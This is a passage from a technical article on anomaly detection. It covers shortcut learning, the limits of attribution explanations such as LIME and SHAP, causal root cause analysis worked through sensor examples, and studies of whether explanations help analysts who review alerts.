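In the example with 500 defect pixels, the background would make up 91% of the score with absolute differences but only 1% with fourth powers. This fits the order of the losses. But the version with fourth powers still lost 8 points, so faint differences across the background can't fully explain the losses.

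PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that uses features from a pretrained network to compare small patches of an image. It scores the image by its most unusual patch, so noise can't add up across the image. Even so, its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Most of the drop came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64, while the average for the other four categories fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin, bent bristles that were the defect. If so, the toothbrush result reflects a less visible defect in the new images rather than reliance on the wrong features.

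Blurring every image before it reached the detector, both in training and in use, removed the fine detail and brought all four detectors back to at least 0.92. It would also be useful to compare these results with a detector retrained on the new images without the blur, since the mismatch between training and use may have caused part of the problem.

The blurred version of D2Neighbors also did slightly better on the original images, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.92, so the detector didn't need the fine detail to recognize defects. The detail seems to have acted more like noise that raised the score of every photograph, good or defective, than like the handler's cues. In that case, a new threshold might have recovered some of the loss without any blur, though the F1 scores don't show how much. The factory would still miss a quarter of its defects until someone reset the threshold.

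A pretrained network can also pass a shortcut on to any model that uses it. The same study found that PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them. A classifier built on this network had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19 in the more varied of two X-ray collections.

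### Does the fault lie in the detector or in the data?

In an earlier study, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the origin of such effects in three detectors. These were a kernel density estimate, an autoencoder, and a deep one-class model, which measures how far an image lies from a central point in a network's feature space. For each product category, they calculated

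Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

Detection accuracy is AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the outlined defect, both in percent. The Clever Hans score is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy. On wood, the density estimate had an AUROC of 94.7 and a Clever Hans score of 62.6, so its explanation accuracy was only 32.1. On toothbrushes, the deep model had an AUROC of 96.4 and an explanation accuracy of 20.4.

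This measure can exaggerate the problem. If a heatmap evenly marks half of a defect and nothing else, its cosine similarity is 71%, so even a perfect detector gets a Clever Hans score of 29. But the examples show that many heatmaps really did mark the wrong areas, and Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to how each detector works:

- **Density estimate.** In an image with thousands of pixels, the distances to all training images are similar. The score then behaves like the squared distance from the average training image. Wood grain differs from that average on every board and outweighs a few small holes.
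- **Autoencoder.** A large stain in the centre of a bottle was easier to rebuild than harmless fine detail at the edge, so the edge had the larger error.
- **Deep one-class model.** Its network compresses the image, and some anomalies hardly affect the result. For an open zipper, the model responded mainly to the line where the fabric met the white background.

More training data wouldn't solve these problems. A classifier usually picks up a shortcut because the shortcut correlates with a label. A detector trained only on normal images has no labels showing which differences matter, so its design largely determines which ones affect the score.

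However, a heatmap of the total score doesn't show why a defective board scores higher than a good one. Suppose the grain gives every board about 100 points, and a hole adds 20. The grain then makes up about 83% of the defective board's score, but the detector ranks that board above the others because of the hole. An AUROC of 94.7 on wood is compatible with this, so the heatmap alone doesn't prove that the detector flagged the defective boards for the wrong reason.

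As a partial remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the standardized scores of the three detectors. The combination had a lower AUROC than the deep model alone, but its heatmaps overlapped more often with the real defects.

Shortcuts can also come from the data when the training set includes anomalies. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier recognized horses by a watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a well-known collection had the watermark in the lower left corner, and the classifier failed without it.

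In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) adapted this test to anomaly detection. They trained their detector, FCDD, with horses as the anomalies and other photographs as normal data. Its heatmaps highlighted the watermark, as well as the bars and fences that often appear with horses. FCDD doesn't need a separate explanation method because it outputs a grid of numbers and adds them up to get the anomaly score, so the grid shows which regions raised the score. However, each number depends on a patch of the image, so the grid can't pinpoint individual pixels.

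### A highlighted watermark is not proof

A highlighted watermark is much weaker evidence when the heatmap comes from a separate explanation method. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third.

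The classifiers trained on the uneven version used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP. In all three cases, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, even when the training images had no watermarks.

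Whether a test image had a watermark explained 42% to 72% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, but in the comparison between uneven and balanced data, only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been informative in training. When the colour code was reversed so that bright pixels had low values, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. These methods seem to have responded more to raw pixel values than to what the classifier had learned.

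So the drop in AUROC demonstrated the shortcut, which the heatmaps could not have done. Clark and colleagues studied image classifiers, and their result doesn't directly apply to D2Neighbors or FCDD, whose explanations follow closely from their scoring formulas. But the 2020 study used LRP through a deep network to produce the deep one-class model's heatmaps, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Correct alarms in the wrong places

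*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* used LIME and SHAP to check whether an autoencoder's correct alarms were based on the actual defects. The detector flagged 62 of 70 defective hazelnuts and 97 of 119 defective screws. The researchers measured how well the highlighted areas overlapped with outlines of the defects. For each image, they chose the cutoff that gave the best overlap, which favors the explanation.

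For one hazelnut with a cut in its shell, both methods highlighted the top of the nut, which the autoencoder had reconstructed badly. In four examples of correctly flagged screws, the highest attributions were in undamaged areas. The study concludes that some alarms were right for the wrong reasons but does not report how many.

At least one mistake came from the explanation rather than the detector. For a hazelnut with a small hole, LIME highlighted the border. LIME had divided the image into about 100 segments, and none of them fitted the hole. When the researchers used the hole's true outline to draw the segments, LIME located the hole better. Users can't do this in practice, because the outline is what they want to find.

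LIME also explained a different quantity from the detector's anomaly score, which is the largest error at any single pixel. The researchers replaced segments of the image with their reconstructions and used LIME to explain the mean squared change. Each segment adds its own squared error to this mean regardless of the others, so LIME's weights essentially give the total squared error in each segment. A large segment with many moderate errors can therefore rank above the segment containing the pixel that triggered the alarm. Checking whether that pixel lies on the defect would be a simpler test of the detector.

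### When nobody can see the defect

Wrong features are harder to spot in a table than in a photograph, where anyone can see that wood grain isn't a hole. An attribution of 25 points to sensor 2 doesn't show whether the detector is responding to a hot machine or to a quirk of the logging software. A factory's equivalent of the new resizing method might be a logger that starts storing one-minute averages instead of single readings. This would smooth the data, and a detector that had relied on the noise might miss faults.

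Unfaithful explanations are harder to recognize in tables too. Random changes to a record of network traffic can produce impossible combinations of values, such as an average packet size below the minimum. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can agree on every valid record and still receive different explanations if the explanation method also queries invalid ones.

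Researchers tested LIME on 12 combinations of classifier and data set. In six of them, standard LIME chose the same top features every time. When the researchers changed the sampling and corrected records that broke the rules, the average overlap between runs in these six cases fell to 0.575. A faithfulness score based on replacing the top features switched between positive and negative in five of the 12 combinations. An analyst who trusted standard LIME because it always chose the same features would have been relying on how LIME drew its samples.

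Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the detector's shortcut is plausible. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists run-to-failure bias among the flaws of common time series benchmarks, and *PaAno* notes that some data sets place anomalies only at the end of a series. A detector can do well on such data if its score rises with time. If one column records a machine's operating hours, an explanation might correctly name that column as the main reason for an alarm, and an engineer might conclude that the machine is wearing out. But the explanation would be the same if the recording had stopped at the first fault, whatever caused the fault.

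Audio recordings have similar problems. In clinical speech data, recording conditions alone can predict a diagnosis, according to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026). *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) deliberately created such a shortcut by adding coughs to recordings of happy speech, which raised AUROC for recognizing happiness from 0.761 to 0.943. Anyone who didn't know about the coughs could have mistaken the increase for better emotion recognition.

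Several drug discovery studies mistakenly concluded that neural networks had learned how drug molecules interact with proteins, because the networks predicted fairly accurately how strongly the two bind. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes how control calculations and explanations later showed that the predictions depended largely on memorized molecules. Similar molecules often bind to the same proteins with similar strength, so memorization was enough to do well on the tests. Users of anomaly detectors usually lack the labels that these researchers could check their models against.

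## Why do these explanations not identify causes, and what would?

Attributions and counterfactuals contain causal information about the detector, not about the machine it monitors. An engineer can therefore replace the wrong part even when the detector uses sensible features and the explanation describes it faithfully.

### Causes of the score

If changing only one input of a detector changes the anomaly score, that input caused the change. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by distinguishing a true feature of an object, such as a machine's temperature, from the number entered into the model. Although true temperatures influence one another, one can set any input to any value without changing the others.

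Because the inputs determine the algorithm's output, setting some of them and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution is a real experiment on the algorithm. It requires no further causal knowledge, such as how the real-world features they represent affect each other. This is the same calculation as marginal replacement, which Janzing and colleagues consider right in principle and not just an easier approximation to conditional replacement.

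For the reading (0, 3), marginal SHAP attributes 24 points to sensor 2 because the number 3 in the second input field raises the score. This doesn't show that the problem started at sensor 2. Some researchers call such attributions "interventional", which is correct for the algorithm but easy to misread as a claim about the machine. In *XION*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) describe a line of research that defines root causes as the features with the highest importance in a detector, and they object that this implicitly equates attribution with causation.

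### Two machines with the same data

A post hoc method uses the detector, the observation and usually some background data. Suppose two machines work differently inside, but their normal readings have the same distribution. The same detector and background data then suit both. If both machines produce the same anomalous reading, LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search will give the same explanation for both. If the root causes differ, that explanation is wrong about at least one machine. A larger training set or a more accurate detector wouldn't help, because both machines would still share it.

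Such a pair is easy to construct. Until now, the two sensors measured nearly the same temperature. Suppose instead that sensor 1 is on a motor and sensor 2 is on a gearbox, and that both record correctly. In machine A, the motor heats the gearbox:

x₁ = n₁ and x₂ = 0.8x₁ + n₂.

In machine B, the gearbox heats the motor:

x₂ = n₂ and x₁ = 0.8x₂ + n₁.

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent and Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for the part that heats and 0.36 for the part that is heated. Both machines then have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so no amount of normal data can distinguish them.

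Now both machines produce the reading (0, 3). In machine A, n₁ is 0 and n₂ is 3, which is five times its standard deviation of 0.6. The squared standardized noise terms are (0, 25), so the gearbox's mechanism failed, perhaps because it lost its oil.

In machine B, the gearbox is three standard deviations above its mean. About one normal reading in 370 is at least that far from the mean in either direction. The gearbox should have warmed the motor to about 2.4, but the motor is at 0, four standard deviations too cool. The squared noise terms are 16 for the motor and 9 for the gearbox, so the motor's mechanism is the more surprising. The gearbox may have been working hard while the motor's cooling fan was stuck at full speed. All four definitions of SHAP compared earlier rank sensor 2, the gearbox, first, which is right for machine A and wrong for this version of machine B.

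Both pairs add up to 25. For linear Gaussian models, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared standardized noise terms, whichever variable comes first. The normal data are enough to determine this total, but dividing it between the variables requires the causal order. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) shows more generally that a measure of a joint observation's abnormality can be divided among the individual causal mechanisms if those mechanisms are independent.

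More variables allow many more candidate models. *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery* (2026) uses the fact that a covariance matrix can be factorized for every possible order of the variables. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orders, and each order gives a linear model that fits the covariance matrix perfectly. Once someone supplies the right order, the covariance matrix determines all the other parameters.

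Causal direction is hardest to infer from Gaussian data. If the noise is non-Gaussian or the relationships are nonlinear, the data can contain evidence of that direction. Causal discovery algorithms search for this evidence under further assumptions, but LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches don't.

Conditional SHAP comes closest to the causal answers. It computes the right answer for each machine but gives their average, (7, 16), which is right for neither. Taking sensor 1 first produces (−1, 24), the noise terms of machine A, and taking sensor 2 first produces (15, 8), the noise terms of machine B, with each term reduced by its normal average of 1.

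### Acting on a counterfactual

A counterfactual looks more practical because it specifies a change, but someone has to make that change in a machine where one part heats another. Suppose a technician warms the motor to 2.4. If the gearbox stays at 3, the calculated score falls from 25 to 9, the lowest it can reach by changing the motor alone.

In machine A, the extra heat also reaches the gearbox. Whatever added 3 to the gearbox's temperature is still there, so the gearbox rises to 0.8 × 2.4 + 3 = 4.92, and the score rises to about 30.8. In machine B, the motor doesn't heat the gearbox, so the score falls to 9 as expected. Cooling the gearbox to 1.82, another of the earlier counterfactuals, works in machine A, but in machine B it also cools the motor to −0.94 and leaves the score at about 19.3.

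| Action | Score on paper | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the motor to 2.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 + 21.8 = 30.8 | 9.0 |
| Cool the gearbox to 1.82 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 + 10.1 = 19.3 |

The failed actions would not work at any other temperature either. If the technician holds the motor of machine A at a temperature a, the score is a² + 25, which is at least 25. If the technician holds the gearbox of machine B at b, the score is b² + 16, which is at least 16. Both scores stay above the threshold of 9.21. In both machines, the technician has to act on the part whose mechanism failed.

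Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Recourse* that, in general, making only the changes in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the promised result only if the changed variables don't affect other variables. Holding all the affected variables fixed also works, but may be expensive or impossible. Because counterfactual explanations ignore causal structure, Karimi et al. suggest calling them "contrastive" instead.

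In their main example, a bank turns down an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. It approves loans when the salary plus five times the savings reaches $225,000. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if applicants save 30% of any raise, a raise to $85,000 also lifts savings to $28,000, which is enough for approval, so the counterfactual changes are larger than necessary. A counterfactual can also fail completely, as in machine A. A farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill because a model recommends a higher altitude also lowers the paddy's temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve.

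Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort rather than the closest point. For each candidate action, they infer the noise terms from the observation, change the chosen variables, and recalculate every variable downstream. On German credit data, the older methods' advice for 50 rejected applicants took on average 39% more effort with one model and 65% more with another. The older advice would have required one applicant to wait six years, while the new advice would have required him to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

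That comparison favours the new method by construction, because it measures effort in the same causal model that the method optimizes. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that one can recover each noise term exactly. For the credit data, Karimi and colleagues chose a causal graph and fitted its equations with linear regressions, so errors in the graph would carry over into the advice.

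For anomaly detectors, it also matters that some features can change even though people cannot change them directly. Nobody can edit their credit score, for example, but it changes when their income does. DCFO and similar methods let users hold such features constant during the counterfactual search, but the real feature may change anyway.

### Giving SHAP a causal order

Each of the two orders gives the right answer for one of the two machines, so an obvious remedy is to specify which order SHAP uses. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, so two features that carry the same information no longer have to get equal shares, but the other three axioms still hold. The method works with partial knowledge of the causal order, and with none it reduces to ordinary Shapley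 values.

Frye and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. The two values measure different things, so the network may hardly use sex directly despite its large asymmetric value.

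An order doesn't describe every causal structure, however. In the original two-sensor example, the machine's temperature drives both sensors, and neither sensor affects the other. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) handles this case by replacing conditional distributions with interventional ones. Fixing a feature then changes the features it affects, but not its causes or other correlates. The table shows what each method gives for the reading (0, 3).

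| Method | Machine A (1 drives 2) | Machine B (2 drives 1) | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | (−1, 24) | (−1, 24) | (−1, 24) |
| Conditional SHAP | (7, 16) | (7, 16) | (7, 16) |
| Asymmetric SHAP | (−1, 24) | (15, 8) | (7, 16) |
| Causal SHAP | (−1.9, 24.9) | (7.9, 15.1) | (−1, 24) |

The first two rows can't change because these methods use only the detector and the data. Heskes and colleagues show the same for four causal structures with identical data. Suppose the season affects the temperature, which affects how many bikes people rent. If a model uses only temperature, its marginal explanation for a 13-degree day is the same in autumn and winter, although 13 degrees is warm for winter.

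For machine B, causal SHAP still ranks sensor 2 first, although the motor's mechanism is the more surprising one. Causal SHAP measures how much setting each variable to its observed value changes the expected score, including through the variables it affects, and averages over both orders in which the variables can be set. The ranking is correct by that measure, because a hot gearbox raises the score a lot. But the size of a variable's effect doesn't show whether its own mechanism failed, so even a causal attribution may not identify the root cause.

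Asymmetric SHAP does match the noise terms here, but its values can change even when the data and the network stay the same. Heskes and colleagues show this with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, both inputs get a value of 1/4. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2.

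Both methods require the user to supply the causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025), a software package that implements them, takes as input at least a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, the places where hidden common causes operate. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal replacement for explaining a model and interventional replacement for explaining a causal system. The paper relies on partial orders because analysts often lack more detailed causal knowledge.

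### From features to noise terms

Root cause analysis needs to divide the anomaly among mechanisms, not feature values. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) assumes a known causal graph and gives each variable a conditional outlier score. This score is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme, given the variable's direct causes. A variable gets a low score if its value is extreme only because its causes' values are.

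They also show why picking the most extreme variable isn't enough. Let y = x + n, where x and n are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If x is 2 and n is 1, then y is 3, which is 2.1 standard deviations from its mean. This makes y a stronger outlier than x, which is 2 standard deviations from its mean. But most of y's deviation came from x, and a noise value of 1 is ordinary.

In machine A, the conditional score for the reading (0, 3) is 0 for the motor and 14.4 for the gearbox. In machine B, it is 9.7 for the motor and 5.9 for the gearbox. These are the same diagnoses as before, expressed as probabilities.

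A company often wants to explain one particular outcome, such as a slow website or an overheated gearbox. Janzing and colleagues write the target as a function of all the noise terms upstream and use Shapley values to divide the target's outlier score among them. The players in this game are the noise terms instead of the features. They are independent, so the problem of filling in correlated absent features disappears. Budhathoki and colleagues developed the approach further in 2022. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms*, and later papers describe the procedure roughly like this:

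1. Fit an equation for each variable, given its direct causes, to normal data.
2. Subtract each equation's prediction from the anomalous value to get the noise terms.
3. Replace some of these noise terms with normal ones and recalculate the target's outlier score.
4. Average the changes into a Shapley value for each noise term.

When the gearbox of machine A is the target, a temperature of 3 has an outlier score of 5.9. Under the 2019 definition, the gearbox's own noise contributes 9.8 to this score and the motor's noise contributes −3.9, because an ordinary motor temperature makes such a hot gearbox even less likely. In machine B, the gearbox's noise contributes all 5.9 and the motor's contributes nothing.

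That correctly explains why machine B's gearbox is hot, but it doesn't reveal the stuck fan, because the motor isn't upstream of the gearbox. Choosing the motor as the target wouldn't help, because its temperature is exactly average and has an outlier score of 0. The conditional scores do flag the motor's temperature. Finding the fault therefore requires knowing which question to ask, as well as knowing the graph.

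*Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) raises further problems for medicine. The scores require each noise term's distribution in healthy people, which is hard to establish in biology. If researchers estimate it from a mix of healthy and sick people, the scores change with the share of sick people, even when the disease works in the same way. The exact calculation also requires considering every order of the noise terms. Yokoyama and colleagues found in simulations that Shapley-based root cause analysis can perform poorly when the disturbance is smaller than the ordinary noise, or when the faulty variable doesn't affect the target.

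The 2024 paper by Nguyen, Tran and colleagues adds faults in the links between variables, such as a broken router between two healthy servers. A single reading is often not enough to tell these faults from faults in the variables themselves. If machine A reads (3, 0), the gearbox may have lost 2.4 units of heat, or heat may have stopped flowing from the motor. If it reads (0, 3), a link that multiplies the motor's temperature can't be responsible, because the motor is at 0.

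*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a newer method from the same group. "Score" in the title means the gradient of the log density, not the anomaly score. SIREN replaces Shapley values with integrated gradients over the noise terms, along paths that a diffusion process traces from the outlier back to normal data. It allows nonlinear relationships and noise whose size depends on a variable's causes, but it still assumes a known graph without cycles, no hidden common causes and independent noise.

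The table shows how well several methods ranked the true root causes. A score of 100 means that all the true causes ranked ahead of the other variables. The supply chain column counts only the top-ranked variable.

| Method | Random graphs | Cloud services | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Shapley values over noise terms | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Integrated gradients with noisy links (BIGEN) | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
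| Size of each noise term (CIRCA) | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Plain z-scores | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

Every method that used a graph beat plain z-scores, so knowing the graph helps. On the cloud services, where the relations were linear, the older Shapley method did as well as SIREN. But all the data were simulated, and the researchers gave the methods the true graph. On the water treatment plant discussed earlier, CIRCA's reported top-3 recall was zero.

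### Broken sensor or changed machine?

All of these calculations assume that the sensors record correctly. If sensor 2 misread the temperature, the gearbox was never hot, and the gearbox's noise term describes something that didn't happen. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) therefore gives each variable a true value and a recorded one. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value and affects variables downstream, while a measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value.

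Suppose machine A also has a bearing with a third sensor, and the gearbox heats the bearing just as the motor heats the gearbox. If the gearbox really is at 3, the bearing should be near 2.4. A bearing reading of 0 could mean that two mechanisms failed at once or that sensor 2 gave one false reading. Suhr and colleagues prefer the explanation with fewer faults unless the evidence against it is strong.

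With two sensors, this changes the diagnosis of machine B. If the fan is stuck, the gearbox must also have been unusually hot at the same time. If sensor 2 misread, the motor's ordinary temperature needs no further explanation. If both kinds of fault are equally common and produce the same range of values, a false reading from sensor 2 is about 90 times as probable as a stuck fan. An engineer who knows that the sensor works can rule out a false reading, but nobody can do so from the score alone.

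In machine A, an overheated gearbox and a faulty sensor produce the same data, because the gearbox affects nothing else that anyone measures. Suhr and colleagues prove that even infinite data can't separate the two types at variables without effects if both produce the same distribution of wrong values. A second thermometer would show whether the gearbox had overheated.

The CALI (Causal Anomaly Localization and Inspection) algorithm needs a graph but no clean training data. It fits each mechanism in a way that limits the influence of outliers. It starts by treating every observation as normal and adds a fault only if this improves the fit by more than a penalty for extra faults. In a test with three variables, it came close to the results of an exhaustive search in about 48 seconds, while the exhaustive search took 1,191 seconds.

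On data from a physical test device called Causal Chambers, CALI found 90% of the root causes at medium fault strength when given the true graph. Only one other method matched this, and only with strong faults. On measurements of proteins in cells, where the disturbances were weak, every method did poorly. When CALI found the right protein, it usually also identified the type of fault correctly.

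Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. It classified one distance as a measurement error because the taxi had supposedly covered 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, more than three times the speed of sound. It marked two $52 fares as changes of mechanism. They were the fixed price for trips to or from Kennedy airport, so the usual link between distance and price really was missing, but nothing had gone wrong. As with the holidays in the Indian office building, the model did not include a rule that people knew about.

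The separation between true and recorded values also fails if a machine acts on its own readings, because a measurement anomaly can then have downstream effects, which this model doesn't allow. In the water treatment attacks, for example, a false value from a chemical sensor shut down a filtering stage.

### Assumptions about the fault instead of the graph

When the causal graph is unknown, an assumption about the fault can partly replace it. One such assumption is that exactly one mechanism failed. For (0, 3), machine A's causal order gives squared noise terms of 0 and 25, so only one is extreme, while machine B's order gives 16 and 9, so both are. Machine A's order fits the assumption better, which makes the gearbox the more likely root cause. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes earlier work that finds root causes in linear models by rearranging the variables and factorizing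 the covariance matrix. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) considers graphs with feedback loops, and its simulations suggest that the method needs about ten times as many samples as features.

This reasoning would still give the wrong diagnosis for machine B, whose fan was stuck, because its hot gearbox was a coincidence. Under the single-fault assumption, such coincidences count against an explanation, but they can't be ruled out.

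Other methods without a graph assume that the root cause has the highest anomaly score. The example with x = 2 and y = 3 shows how ordinary noise can violate this assumption. A weaker version holds if scores are negative logarithms of tail probabilities. In that case, the chance that an outlier scoring at least c comes with an effect scoring at least c + Δ is at most e^(−Δ). The probability of an effect outscoring its cause by 5 points would therefore be below 1%.

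*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses this principle in reverse, to test a proposed graph with a single outlier. The test assumes at most one root cause. Under machine B's graph, the motor's temperature has a p-value of 0.00006 if the gearbox was the root cause, and the gearbox's temperature has a p-value of 0.0027 if the motor was. Both p-values are small, so the graph looks wrong. Machine A's graph passes because, if the gearbox failed, only the motor's temperature remains to be explained, and it is ordinary.

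So one anomaly can reveal what any number of normal readings can't, because a failed mechanism acts like a small experiment. But Orchard and colleagues point out that the test isn't valid if someone chose the observation because it was anomalous, which is how most alarms arise. The calculation also assumes that the sensors work. If sensor 2 is faulty, the graph of machine B fits the reading well.

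A deliberate experiment is more reliable where it is possible. If an engineer warms the motor slightly and the gearbox warms too, the motor heats the gearbox. If the engineer swaps the two sensors and the high reading moves with sensor 2, that sensor is at fault.

### When the top-ranked feature is the root cause

Methods that ignore causes still often find them, and the example of the machine with three sensors shows when this happens. One can predict each sensor's reading from the other two and divide the prediction error by its usual size. XION does this for network traffic. It learns from harmless traffic which features depend on one another and raises an alarm when at least two of them deviate too much from their predicted values. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explicitly make no causal claims about these broken relations.

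XION's formula amounts to treating every feature as the effect of the others. For the two-sensor reading (0, 3), it gives deviations of 4 and 5. Their squares, 16 and 25, are each sensor's noise term in the machine where that sensor comes second. On one of two data sets, XION found 99% to 100% of the attack traffic, compared with 39% to 72% for an isolation forest, but it also flagged 17% of harmless traffic, compared with the forest's 10%.

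The table shows this measure and the Mahalanobis split for the motor, gearbox and bearing of machine A. In all three cases, the fault is at the gearbox.

| Event | Readings | Deviation from prediction | Mahalanobis split | Squared noise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 2 misreads | (0, 3, 0) | (4.0, 6.4, 4.0) | (0, 41, 0) | (0, 25, 16) |
| Gearbox overheats | (0, 3, 2.4) | (4.0, 3.9, 0) | (0, 25, 0) | (0, 25, 0) |
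| Motor is hot, gearbox fails to warm up | (3, 0, 0) | (5.0, 3.1, 0) | (25, 0, 0) | (9, 16, 0) |

Both methods find the misreading sensor, and a graph is not needed to do so. For Gaussian data, this is always true when one sensor misreads and the others are at their means, because a healthy sensor's deviation is smaller than the faulty one's by a factor equal to their partial correlation (the correlation that remains after accounting for the other sensors).

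When the gearbox really overheats, it also heats the bearing, whose high reading makes the gearbox's reading look more plausible. The healthy motor then has a slightly larger deviation than the gearbox. The Mahalanobis split still gets this case right because the motor is at its mean. But when the gearbox fails to react to a hot motor, both methods rank the motor first. Only the noise terms identify the gearbox, and computing them requires knowing the causal order.

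Attribution is therefore most likely to find the root cause when a fault pushes a variable far from its usual value, the variable's own causes are normal, and the fault doesn't spread far. If all the variables are independent, a fault can't spread. In the tests by Suhr and colleagues, SHAP applied to an autoencoder, with no causal graph, matched CALI with the true graph on strong faults in Causal Chambers. It beat CALI when CALI had to learn the graph from data. They suspect the device's shallow graph helped, since no causal chain in it has more than two steps. The learned graphs were also quite different from the true one, even when the algorithm learned them from data without anomalies.

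## Do explanations help the people who review alerts?

Even an explanation that ranks the right feature first helps only if it leads someone to use the alert better. In a bank or a security team, an analyst decides whether a flagged payment or login is a real problem, then blocks it, lets it through or passes it to a colleague. A plant operator does much the same with a sensor reading, but may also have to find the fault. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on fieldwork in a security operations centre, describes this work as frequent and repetitive. Analysts gathered evidence from several systems, but the final decision depended on what they knew about their own organization.

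Explanations could make analysts more confident, faster, more likely to agree with the detector, more often right, or better at finding the fault. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose 30 of 100 alerts are real, and the explanations persuade an analyst to accept all of them. The analyst will be fast, confident and in full agreement with the detector, but will have accepted 70 false alarms. So far, confidence is the only one of the five that experiments have repeatedly shown to improve. The most careful experiments used classifiers trained on labelled cases, not unsupervised detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about anomaly scores.

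### Students and a classifier's alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) ran an early controlled test, reported in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They trained a random forest to predict from five census features whether a person earned more than $50,000, and treated each positive prediction as an alert. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether each of ten alerts was correct. The students saw each alert first with the feature values and the model's confidence score, then again with a SHAP chart.

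The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference wasn't significant, and a further test ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in either direction. In a separate round, SHAP made no meaningful difference to the mental effort they reported.

Because the students saw the same alert twice, some may have kept their first answer. The second experiment avoided this by showing each alert once, either with or without SHAP. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics grades, based on 13 features. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but this estimate was much less precise than the first, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

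SHAP did influence what people paid attention to. For one alert, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 11 of 29 with SHAP. But when the students in the first experiment wrote about their reasoning, they mentioned the model's confidence score more than any other evidence except the feature values. If an explanation seemed counter-intuitive, they typically adjusted the score in their heads. Weerts and colleagues find this reliance worrying because such scores often don't match the true probabilities. An anomaly score of 25 would be an even worse guide, since it isn't meant to be the probability of a fault.

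### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Professionals might use explanations better than students do. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three fraud analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer. The analysts saw only payments about which the retailer's model was uncertain, and half of these were fraudulent. They reviewed 200 with the payment data alone, 200 with the model's score as well, and 300 with each of three explanation methods added to the score: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models).

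Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) describe a more realistic version with the same analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and each condition had 500 payments. Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, which added ten minutes to its decision time. Two new conditions showed fake explanations made of either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

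| Information shown | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Time | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
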